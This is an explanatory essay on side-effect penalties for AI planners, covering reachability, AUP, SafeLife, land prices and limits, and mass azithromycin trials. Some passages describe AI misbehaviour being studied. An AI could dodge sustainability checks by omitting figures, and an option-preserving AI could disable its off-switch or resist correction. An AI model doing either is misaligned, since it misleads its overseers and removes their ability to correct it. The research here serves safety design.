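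The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) publishes criteria for judging pathways, but only three concern sustainability: underground storage, food supply and bioenergy. Neither water nor wildlife has its own check, although the bioenergy limit is partly meant to protect habitats. A pathway that doesn't report a quantity is labelled "not assigned" for that check, as 1,019 pathways were for food. That is sensible when modellers are sharing old results, but an AI whose plans had to avoid warnings from these checks could do so by leaving the figures out. Its designers should therefore treat a missing figure as a failure.

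Averages hide other harms. IAMC's latest criteria flag a concern about food when the supply drops below 2,520 kilocalories per person per day. Africa and the Middle East eat less than that today, but Fujimori and colleagues expect them to reach at least 2,690 by 2050 without new climate policy. If a policy then cut the supply by 110 kilocalories, the region would still be above the threshold, even though the hunger tool would show many more people below their minimum. The tool uses a single curve for each country, so it can't show whether the hungry are city workers who buy all their food or families who lost their fields to a plantation.

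The effects on nature are also uneven. New forests occupy up to 15% of the remaining refugia in developing countries, compared with about 7% in richer ones. The developing countries are often those that did the least to cause the warming.

Some effects appear only when a programme is very large, so a pilot project won't reveal them. Ten thousand hectares of energy crops won't change the world price of wheat, but 720 million hectares probably would. Models can project such effects, but only by extrapolating well beyond anything people have observed. For example, economists use past price changes to estimate how families respond to higher food prices. Fujimori and colleagues say this response needs more study because the carbon prices in their scenarios are so extreme.

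## Measuring changes that nobody listed

Checks for hunger, habitat or storage space can't find a harm that nobody thought of. Impact penalties are meant to guard against such harms. They subtract βd from the AI's task reward, where d is the distance from the baseline and β is a weight. The designers don't specify what d should protect, so d needs to grow whenever something important changes.

The three best-known measures depend on what is still possible after the agent acts. Adding up all the differences would be a poor choice, because it treats a box the agent pushed across a room much like one it jammed permanently in a corner.

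### States that are out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. In their model the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, and R(x; y) describes how easily the AI can get from state x to state y. If the journey takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is 1 or slightly less. If the journey is impossible, R is 0. The distance between the present state s and the baseline s′ is

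d(s; s′) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

This is the average loss of reachability. States that have become easier to reach don't make up for the others.

Suppose a lake has three species of fish, each either present or extinct, so there are eight possible states. The AI can kill off any species but cannot bring one back. With γ = 1, all eight states are reachable at first. Once one species is gone, the four states that include it are unreachable, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after the second extinction and 0.875 after the third.

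An older penalty depended only on whether the AI could return to the starting state. That penalty would reach its maximum after the first extinction, so the AI would have no reason to spare the other two species. Krakovna and colleagues showed the same fault in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short path that jams the box in a corner, or a slightly longer one that leaves the box movable. Neither path lets it restore the exact starting arrangement. The agent jammed the box under the older penalty, whichever baseline it had, but took the longer path with relative reachability.

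The newer measure also has a weakness in the lake example. The first extinction adds 0.5 to the distance, the second 0.25 and the third only 0.125, so an AI that has already done a lot of irreversible damage receives only a small penalty for doing more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. Suitable weights would make each extinction count equally, but someone would have to specify what matters.

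The exact measure also needs R for every pair of states. With thirty species instead of three, there would be about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

### The ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the total score that the AI could achieve on that goal if it took action a now and did its best from then on. Qᵢ(∅) is the same total if it does nothing now. The AI's reward for action a is

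task reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(∅)),

where λ plays the same part as β.

Suppose an AI that does nothing could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals. Damming a river would lower the first score to 4 and raise the second to 14. The total change is 6 + 4 = 10, and the total score if the AI does nothing is 20, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying that by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.34 points. If the task reward for the dam is 1 point, the AI will still build it.

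Random goals can protect what people care about because many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner and colleagues normally used thirty random goals, but five were enough in one of their grids.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, mainly because of the off-switch. An AI can't pursue any goal after people switch it off, so disabling the switch greatly increases its scores compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

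The 2019 experiments used five small grids. In four of them the agent had to reach a goal square, and in the vase grid it earned its reward by rescuing the vase.

| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning by trial and error | AUP, planning with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of the corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
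| Leave the off-switch working | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescue a vase and not put it back | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Let a pallet reach the person waiting for it | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which failed the vase test because of its baseline and the off-switch test because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The only version that left the off-switch alone had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead.

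### The ability to carry out future tasks

Side effects matter partly because people may want something else from the same world later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* builds this idea into a bonus. If F(i) is the probability that people will next ask for task i, and the AI would need nᵢ steps to complete it, the bonus is

β × (sum of F(i) × γ to the power nᵢ).

The AI receives the full bonus when its present task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each step before then.

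In this simple form, the bonus encourages interference. For example, an agent can keep every future task involving sushi possible by taking a customer's sushi away. The full method therefore adds a hypothetical second agent that starts from the baseline state, and a task counts as complete only when both agents have finished it. In effect, nᵢ becomes the longer of the two agents' times.

Suppose people are equally likely to ask for a restored wetland or a new port, and γ is 0.9 per year. If the AI does nothing, the wetland will take 5 years and the port 10. If it dredges the estuary, the wetland will take 20 years and the port 2. Without β, the simple bonus is 0.470 for doing nothing and 0.466 for dredging, so the faster port almost makes up for the damage to the wetland. In the full method, the port still counts as taking 10 years, so the bonus for dredging falls to 0.235.

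When each action has only one possible outcome, the full future-task method gives the AI the same incentives as relative reachability. Its hardest tests were puzzles in which an agent collects coins and has to get past boxes without jamming them. Collected coins disappear, so the agent can never return to the starting state. An agent given a bonus for staying able to return there jammed all the boxes, as did an agent with no bonus. The future-task agent jammed none when there were two boxes. With three, the exact method ran out of memory, and a neural network that approximated it jammed about one box per game.

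*Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task bonus as depending on the agent's own ability to complete tasks, and AUP has the same feature. In a small grid, whatever ruins the agent's options usually ruins everybody's. This is less certain for a planetary AI that acts through machines, because machines could carry out most tasks even if the air lost a quarter of its oxygen. The designers would have to measure what people could still do.

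All three measures also depend on how the AI models the world. If its model doesn't include groundwater, emptying an aquifer changes neither the model's state nor the scores. The designers no longer need to list every harm, but their model must be detailed enough to include anything the AI might harm.

### SafeLife

The first tests of these penalties used worlds with a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each new cell in a blue area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn nothing and break easily, and a small disturbance can spread far.

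The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use this score only for testing. Training an agent on it would just add green cells to a list of things to protect.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with only one auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, although it had no obvious meaning. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

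| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This is a good result for a penalty with no information about green cells. The higher rewards are surprising, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn. They also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting value. That protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent always earned less, and it usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random.

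Turner and colleagues trained and tested the agents on the same eight levels. When they used more levels in the first task, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, the opposite of what had happened in the small grids, and nobody knew why. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

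These experiments are old by AI standards, and the agents were far weaker than today's. They show that a penalty can prevent damage its designers didn't describe, but they give very little evidence about how it would work in an economy.

### An AI that will learn the true objective later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked when this kind of caution is the right policy. In their model, people know the true objective, but the AI knows only how probable each possible objective is. People later tell the AI the true objective, and from then on it pursues that objective perfectly. They proved that until then, the AI should balance its expected reward across the possible objectives against its ability to do well on whichever one turns out to be true.

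If the chance that people tell it is p at every step, the AI should behave as though being in state s were worth

(1 − p) × R(s) + p × V(s),

where R(s) is the average reward over the possible objectives and V(s) is the average of the best totals it could still achieve on them from s. It should also discount the future by an extra factor of 1 − p per step.

For example, suppose a bold plan earns 10 points a year on average and would leave the AI able to earn 220 points once it learns the truth. A cautious plan earns 8 points a year but leaves it able to earn 300. If p is 1% a year, the bold plan is worth 12.1 and the cautious one 10.9. If p is 5%, the cautious plan is worth more, at 22.6 compared with 20.5. The plans are worth the same when p is about 2.4%, which means people would take 41 years on average to correct the AI.

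The case for an impact penalty is therefore strongest when people intend to revise the objective. If a treaty permanently fixes a carbon target, p is close to zero, and the theorem gives the AI little reason to keep other options open.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in the grids with the crate and the person, correcting the agent after 10 of 20 steps. The AUP agent did better than an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random objectives in the crate grid, but on only 493 in the person grid. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the AUP agent scored 472 points more than the ordinary one in the crate grid and 495 more in the person grid. When the true objective was the exact reverse, it scored only 2 and 20 points less.

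They don't prove that AUP or any other existing penalty is the best solution to their problem. They also warn that an AI that protects its own options might prevent people from correcting it, and they think the harder problem is reliably getting an AI to adopt any chosen motive.

### Problems that remain

Lindner and colleagues describe several unsolved problems besides the choice of baseline. One is that a measure of change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts down the plant and a weak one still allows the toxic waste. If the AI discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air as it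 ran the plant, the penalty would discourage that too. The designers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but they could get those wrong, just as they could the original objective.

Delayed effects are also hard to measure, because the usual forecasts assume that the AI does nothing after its action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI planning a jump would have to leave the landing out of its forecast. Any energy project with several stages would raise the same problem. If an AI planned to close a coal plant in the first year and open a wind farm in the second, its forecast for the closure would leave out the wind farm and show a permanent power shortage. Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the forecast on the AI's actual plan instead.

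To set the strength of the penalty, a designer might start with a very strong one and weaken it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that the useful range may be very narrow. After a million small reductions with no effect, the next could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present a method that adjusts the penalty's strength during use, raising it after observed harm and lowering it after safe actions.

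### When the goal is itself a huge change

An impact penalty also counts the change that people asked for. Suppose the example planner no longer has to deliver the full 10 Gt, but earns a credit of $300 for each tonne it delivers, up to 10 Gt a year. It also pays a penalty of k billion dollars for each gigatonne by which it changes emissions, and the same for each 50 million hectares it converts.

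A gigatonne of bioenergy takes 50 million hectares, so it incurs the penalty twice. The planner's gain per gigatonne, in billions of dollars, is:

- clean power: 300 − 80 − k = 220 − k
- bioenergy: 300 − 50 − 2k = 250 − 2k
- direct air capture: 300 − 200 − k = 100 − k

The planner uses the most profitable method first and ignores any method that would lose money. The last column of the table shows what the planner does if the designers exempt the intended cut from the penalty, so that the penalty applies only to land.

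| k | Penalty on carbon and land | Penalty on land only |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 8 Gt bioenergy, 2 Gt clean power | the same |
| 30 to 125 | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt bioenergy | the same |
| 125 to 150 | 6 Gt clean power | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt bioenergy |
| 150 to 220 | 6 Gt clean power | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt air capture |
| Above 220 | nothing | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt air capture |

A moderate penalty works quite well even without the exemption. Once k passes 30, the planner uses 200 million hectares instead of 400 million and still makes the full cut. Air capture could make the full cut without using land, but no value of k produces that result. Because the penalty also applies to the carbon itself, air capture, which is clean but expensive, stops being profitable at k = 100, while bioenergy, which is cheap but damaging, remains profitable until 125. A designer who kept raising k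 to save the remaining land would lose 4 Gt of the cut, and eventually all of it.

With the exemption, the planner meets the full target without taking land once k exceeds 150, because air capture costs $150 a tonne more than bioenergy. A k of 150 is equivalent to charging $3,000 a year for each hectare. The plan costs $1,280 billion a year, the same as when the designers forbade the planner to take land.

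The planner avoids using land only because its penalty has a term for land, so this toy version doesn't protect anything the designers forgot. If air capture polluted rivers, the planner would still choose it. A general measure might catch the pollution, but it would also count the cut in emissions unless the designers found a way to exclude it.

### Exempting the change people asked for

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed one of the first general penalties for side effects. They would describe the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as air pressure in Dhaka, night-time brightness at the South Pole and closing prices in Shanghai. The AI would have to keep the probabilities of these quantities' values close to what they would be if nobody had switched it on. They recognised that this might rule out any useful action, since even the news that an AI had done something could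 affect policy for years.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that people can't list every harm in advance, but usually have a much clearer idea of the good they want, so they can make an exception for it when limiting an AI's impact. One of their methods uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own work to have almost no effect. Because both are running, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it from the Earth. The method fails if either AI can find out that the other is running, which would be hard to prevent in a climate programme that lasted decades. Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

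Another of their methods seems better suited to the climate. The designers choose a clear sign of success and compare the AI's world with worlds where the same success happened without it. In their example, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and the sign of success is an announcement that this stock did best. A random choice would have a one in a thousand chance of the same result, so success without the AI would not be especially strange. For a climate AI, the sign could be an official finding that emissions had fallen by 10 Gt. Cleaner air and closed coal mines would then not count as impact, because they would also be common in worlds where people made the cut themselves.

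This comparison would probably rule out a plan that used up the oxygen, since hardly any human climate programme would end that way. It would be much less useful against ordinary damage. In some of the worlds where people cut 10 Gt by themselves, they would cover hundreds of millions of hectares with energy crops, so an AI that did the same would look normal. The designers would still need lists and limits for the harms that people already know how to cause. The method also works only if people have a reasonable chance of succeeding without the AI, and for the most ambitious targets they may not.

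If the designers exempt the goal's own effects from the penalty, someone has to decide which changes belong to the goal. If they exempt only the tonnes of carbon dioxide, the AI loses reward for every mine that closes and every town that loses its main employer, so it might choose air capture and leave the coal plants running. If they exempt everything that follows from burning less coal, they also exempt any blackouts that result. Engineers can write either rule, but a target in tonnes doesn't settle which one to use, and the choice determines who gains and who loses.

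Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty value could prompt the AI to ask people for guidance instead of reducing its reward. The AI would report, for example, that a plan would close forty mines or convert 200 million hectares of land, and people would say whether they accepted that. The designers would have less to decide in advance about which side effects were acceptable, but the AI's model would have to include the mines and the land, and the AI would have to wait for an answer before acting.

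## Weighing side effects: prices, limits and priorities

If an AI asks whether it may convert 200 million hectares of land, somebody has to decide how much that land matters compared with money and carbon. Designers can also build that decision into the AI beforehand. They can penalize it for every hectare it converts, limit the total, or specify which goal comes first when two conflict. The example planner, with its original target of 10 Gt a year, behaves very differently under each rule.

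### A price on land

In the example, a hectare of energy crops delivers 20 tonnes a year, so a charge of $500 per hectare per year raises the cost of bioenergy from $50 to $75 a tonne. That is still less than the $80 for clean power, so the planner doesn't change its plan. Higher charges work like the impact penalty on land alone and change the plan at the same two points.

| Yearly charge per hectare | Plan | Cost before land charges | Land |
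|---|---|---|---|
| Below $600 | 8 Gt bioenergy, 2 Gt clean power | $560 billion | 400 million hectares |
| $600 to $3,000 | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt bioenergy | $680 billion | 200 million hectares |
| Above $3,000 | 6 Gt clean power, 4 Gt air capture | $1,280 billion | none |

The jumps occur because the planner's costs are linear. The last tonne of bioenergy costs the same as the first, so the planner uses the cheaper method to its maximum, even if it is only slightly cheaper. Raising the charge from $590 to $610 saves 200 million hectares, but raising it further to $2,990 saves no more land.

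A small error in another estimate, such as the cost of clean power, can have the same effect. If clean power really costs $75 a tonne, the planner switches at a charge of $500 instead of $600. A designer who sets the charge at $550 will then get half the land use that the original figures implied, because of a $5 error. A model with only a few methods and fixed costs will have these jumps, but real costs usually rise as the best sites fill up, which smooths them out.

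The right charge is also hard to determine. The US Department of Agriculture puts the average rent for American cropland at about $160 an acre, or $400 a hectare. At that price the planner would take everything. Rent reflects what a farmer can earn from the land, but not the harm to the birds that live there or the higher food prices other people pay when the farm disappears.

### A limit on land

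Suppose the designers instead forbid the planner to take more than 100 million hectares. It then gets 6 Gt from clean power, 2 Gt from bioenergy and 2 Gt from direct air capture, at a cost of $980 billion. No charge would reliably produce this plan. The planner takes 200 million hectares if the charge is just below $3,000 and none if it is just above. At exactly $3,000, it is indifferent between those amounts and anything in between.

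The limit's shadow price is the amount the planner would save each year if it could use one more hectare. That hectare would let it replace 20 tonnes of air capture with bioenergy and save $150 on each, so the shadow price is $3,000 a year. If people think a typical hectare is worth much less than that, the limit is too strict. With a limit of 300 million hectares, the shadow price would be $600 a year.

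In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out whether a price or a limit is safer when a regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. A price caps what people pay to protect each hectare but leaves the amount of land uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount of land but leaves the cost uncertain. He found that a limit does better if harm rises steeply with quantity and the cost of compliance rises slowly. The planner's costs are flat between jumps, so a limit suits it well, especially if the harm gets much worse beyond some point, as it might once plantations start to displace the farms that feed a region.

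Limits can be expensive when the designers are wrong about costs. If air capture cost $600 a tonne instead of $200, the total cost under the same limit would rise to $1,780 billion and the shadow price to $11,000. If air capture could deliver only 1 Gt, the planner couldn't meet its target. One precaution is to have the AI stop and ask people when the shadow price passes an agreed level. Some carbon markets have a similar safety valve, in which the regulator sells extra permits at a fixed price.

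A limit also gives the planner no reason to use less land than the maximum, and it might choose the richest forest because the rule counts only area. Designers can reduce both problems by penalizing land use even below the limit and by setting separate limits for the places that matter most.

### How good are the prices?

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Economists have studied it for decades, probably more carefully than the price of any other side effect, and they still disagree widely. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) put it at $66 in the latest version of the DICE model. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose $190 in 2023, with a range of $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate. Moore and colleagues (2024) combined many published studies with a survey of experts and got an average of $283. Bilal and Känzig (2024), who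 estimated damage from changes in global temperature instead of local temperatures, got more than $1,000.

Official figures also change with governments. The first Trump administration used values of about $1 to $7, and the Biden administration raised its value from $51 to $190. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using any such figure unless the law required it.

Suppose the example planner had no fixed target and earned the social cost of carbon for each tonne it cut. If that cost were $7 a tonne, it would do nothing. It would cut 8 Gt at $66, 14 Gt at $190, and 19 Gt at $283, when it would use every method in full. Unless somebody also charged it for land, it would take 400 million hectares at every price except $7.

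Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the models behind such estimates "close to useless" for policy analysis. He mainly criticized the damage function, the formula that converts a rise in temperature into lost economic output. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 5°C of warming, and economists have little theory for predicting what would happen, so in his view modellers make up the formula.

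Weitzman (2012) compared two formulas for the economic damage from warming. The first, a version of Nordhaus's, divides world output by 1 + (T/20.46)² for warming of T degrees. The second adds another term, (T/6.081) to the power 6.754, to the divisor. At 2.5°C the two formulas nearly agree, with losses of 1.5% and 1.7%. At 6°C the first gives a loss of 8% and the second a loss of 50%. Data from today's climate can hardly distinguish between them.

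The usual reply is that a government that leaves carbon out of its calculations is treating the damage as zero, a value almost nobody defends. A US appeals court made this point in 2008 about a fuel economy rule. The regulator had put no value on carbon because the estimates varied so much, and the court replied that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". Pindyck doesn't want a price of zero either. His survey of experts, published in 2019, produced estimates of $80 to $100 a tonne among the more confident respondents, after he removed outliers, and more than $200 for the whole group.

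The same reply applies to limits, because a limit of 100 million hectares implies a value of $3,000 per hectare even if nobody calculates it.

Better data should help, but progress can be uneven. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without further climate impacts. *Nature* published the study, and a network of central banks built the results into its climate scenarios. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) then found that faulty data from a single country, Uzbekistan, had strongly influenced the results. Without that country's data, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Other critics showed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and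 got 17% for mid-century, but they retracted the article in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction notice.

A loss of 17% would still be enormous, so the retraction is no evidence that climate damage is small. It does show the danger of giving an optimiser a single number. The designers could instead run the planner with a range of prices and see whether the plan changes. Any land charge from $610 to $2,990 gives the same plan, so people who agree that the right figure is in that range don't need to agree on an exact one. If the plan changes within the plausible range, a limit is probably safer.

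### Losses that nobody can undo

Putting a price on a loss treats it as an expense, but no payment can bring back an extinct species. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty makes irreversible losses worse than their average value suggests, because keeping the thing lets people decide later, when they know more. Economists call this benefit option value.

Suppose clearing a forest would save a planner $10,000 a hectare. People think the forest is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18,000 a hectare, and in ten years they will know which. If the planner clears the forest now and pays a charge equal to its average estimated value, $9,000, it expects to gain $1,000. If it waits, it loses ten years of savings, say $2,000, but it can choose to clear the forest only if the forest proves worthless. It then has an even chance of gaining $8,000, so its expected gain is $4,000.

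Option value doesn't always favour delay. A planner that postpones emissions cuts while it studies the forest also causes warming that is hard to reverse. The designers have to compare the two losses and ask which one people are likely to understand better soon.

### The task first

Ranking goals by priority avoids having to convert hectares into dollars. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) ranks the AI's assigned task first and reducing side effects second. If the ranking were strict, the second goal could only decide between plans that did equally well on the first. The example planner has only one cheapest plan, so it would still take 400 million hectares.

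They therefore allow some slack, which is the largest loss on the task that the AI may accept to reduce side effects. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the everyday example of an instruction to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. For the planner, 10% slack means an extra $56 billion, which would replace nearly 2 Gt of bioenergy with clean power and save 93 million hectares.

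*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer version of the work, shows how to calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects altogether. The AI solves its task once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and the slack is the difference between the two results. For the example planner, the slack is $720 billion, more than the original plan cost.

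The AI uses all the slack it gets, even if the last part achieves very little. Saving the first 200 million hectares costs only $120 billion, but saving the rest costs $600 billion. With $720 billion of slack, the AI would spend both amounts, whether or not saving the rest was worth $600 billion.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, such as pushing a box to a goal without dirtying a rug. The agent didn't know in advance that the rug mattered, so it had to learn from feedback. It learned quickly when a person watched and corrected it. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never visited. When reviewers objected only to severe damage, the agent never learned to avoid mild damage. The method also assumes that harm is visible immediately after the action, but for a planetary AI, such feedback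 would often arrive years late.

The more serious problem is that the method puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects. If the planner can't meet its carbon target, even with the slack, without flooding an inhabited valley, it floods the valley. For this reason, the same researchers warn in a survey of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. It would be reasonable for handling noise from wind farms, but not the loss of a region's drinking water.

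### Harm first

An AI can also rank avoiding harm above its goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning methods for ranked goals and used them to impose safety constraints on an agent. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, describes a small simulated world where people ask for water while the AI has its own task to do, and some of the water contains poison. The AI scores each action by the harm it causes or makes unavoidable later. An action that leads to no harm scores 1, failing to bring water in time scores 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0. The AI may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, and it chooses among those by its own reward.

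Balogh also shows why a penalty might not be enough. Suppose the AI gets 3 points for helping and loses 1,000 points for causing harm. It will still prefer the harmful action once its own task is worth more than 1,003 points. With the veto, no reward can make it prefer the harmful action. If the AI's values are known to lie between −M and M, though, any finite penalty above 2M is enough.

The land charge works only while it exceeds the most that a hectare can save the planner. In the example, a hectare can save at most $3,000, so a charge slightly above that keeps the planner off the land. If the planner developed a crop that delivered 40 tonnes a hectare, each hectare could save it $6,000 compared with air capture, so it would pay the charge and start planting. A limit on hectares would still restrict how much land it could use.

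A veto is much harder to apply to the whole planet than to a few thirsty people. Closing coal mines harms miners, and leaving them open harms people through warming and dirty air. In Balogh's world, failing to help also counts as harm, so the AI can't avoid harm by doing nothing. When an action affects several people, its score is the lowest individual score, and when no action reaches 0.5, the AI has to choose from those with the highest score. With eight billion people, every plan would probably leave somebody with a score of 0. All the plans would then tie, so the veto would allow them all and the AI would choose among them according to its own task.

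A planetary veto should therefore cover only a few grave harms that at least one acceptable plan can avoid. "Do not reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere" is a good candidate. "Do not make anyone worse off" would either stop the programme or, under Balogh's tie-breaking rule, have no effect.

### When the average looks good

A plan can satisfy any of these rules overall and still treat some people very badly. This is especially likely with prices, because market values depend on what people can pay. A family that lives on $1,000 a year can't offer $3,000 to keep a hectare, however much it depends on the land. A planner using market values would therefore tend to put plantations where people are poorest. In the models, strict climate policies already raise hunger mostly in poor countries.

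*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives a medical example with four patients, who can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. The plan with the best total, 30, gives everyone surgery both times, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Giving surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful choices to a quarter. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the harm rate, which is the chance that a person does worse than under the alternative.

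Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, because each patient gets only one treatment at a time. Suppose surgery improves a patient's score by 1 point on average, and scores under each treatment have a standard deviation of 2. If a patient's results under the two treatments are unrelated, surgery harms about 36% of patients. If the results have a correlation of 0.9, it harms about 13%. An ordinary trial would produce the same data in both cases. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to show how much the estimated harm rate depends on the one assumed.

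### An antibiotic for every young child

Azithromycin is an antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria. In parts of Africa, health workers give it to all young children twice a year, whether or not they are ill, to reduce child deaths. The most worrying side effect is resistance to macrolides, the group of antibiotics that includes azithromycin.

The first large trial designed to measure the effect on deaths was called MORDOR, from a French phrase meaning roughly "oral macrolides to reduce deaths with an eye on resistance". In this trial, reported in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, Keenan, Bailey and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned communities in three countries to receive azithromycin or a placebo. The table shows annual deaths per 1,000 children aged 1 to 59 months.

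| Country | Placebo | Azithromycin |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Malawi | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Tanzania | 5.5 | 5.4 |

*Causes of death after biannual azithromycin treatment* reports that deaths fell by 13.5% overall, but that the difference was statistically significant only in Niger. Treating 1,000 children there for a year prevented about five deaths. In Tanzania, the same number of doses prevented 0.1 deaths, if any, and presumably still encouraged antibiotic resistance.

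*Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (Doan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later trial in Niger, AVENIR, found a 13.9% reduction in deaths when all children under five received the drug. The drug doesn't always reduce deaths, even in places with high mortality. CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5* mentions an earlier trial in Mali and Burkina Faso, where adding azithromycin to seasonal malaria drugs made no difference to deaths.

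Resistance did increase. Earlier studies in Niger had found two to seven times as much macrolide resistance in treated communities as in untreated ones. In AVENIR, Doan and colleagues measured resistance genes in 150 communities after two years. In the gut, treated communities had 1.16 times as much macrolide resistance as those given the placebo. In the nose and throat they had about twice as much, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference could have been due to chance. Resistance to other kinds of antibiotics didn't detectably increase.

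Doan and colleagues think the fall from a factor of two or more to 1.16 probably reflects more resistance in the untreated communities rather than an improvement in the treated ones, perhaps because people in the untreated communities now use more antibiotics. Resistant bacteria may also have spread between villages. The study counted resistance genes, and nobody yet knows how many infections will become untreatable as a result.

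Without that number, nobody can put a credible price on the resistance. WHO (2020) used conditions instead. Its guideline recommends against giving azithromycin to children everywhere. It allows countries in sub-Saharan Africa to consider it for infants aged 1 to 11 months if:

- more than 60 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 die before the age of five
- the country continuously monitors deaths, adverse effects and resistance
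- it also strengthens other child survival programmes, including seasonal malaria drugs where WHO recommends them

The mortality threshold limits the programme to places where it is likely to save many lives. The panel weighed present patients against future ones and reasoned that, because the risk of resistance is unknown and later deaths are hypothetical, programmes are justified where they would probably reduce child deaths substantially. It also judged that the families concerned would care more about children's lives than about resistance, though it based this on its members' experience. The recommendations require monitoring but don't set a level of resistance at which a programme should stop, which an AI following them would need.

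The age limit was partly meant to reduce the number of people taking the drug, and MORDOR had suggested that infants benefited most. AVENIR tested the limit directly. *Spillover of Azithromycin Mass Drug Administration and Child Survival* (Arzika, Amza and colleagues, 2025) reports deaths per 1,000 infants per year under each policy.

| Who received azithromycin | Infant deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.9 |
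| Infants only | 22.3 |
| All children aged 1 to 59 months | 18.5 |

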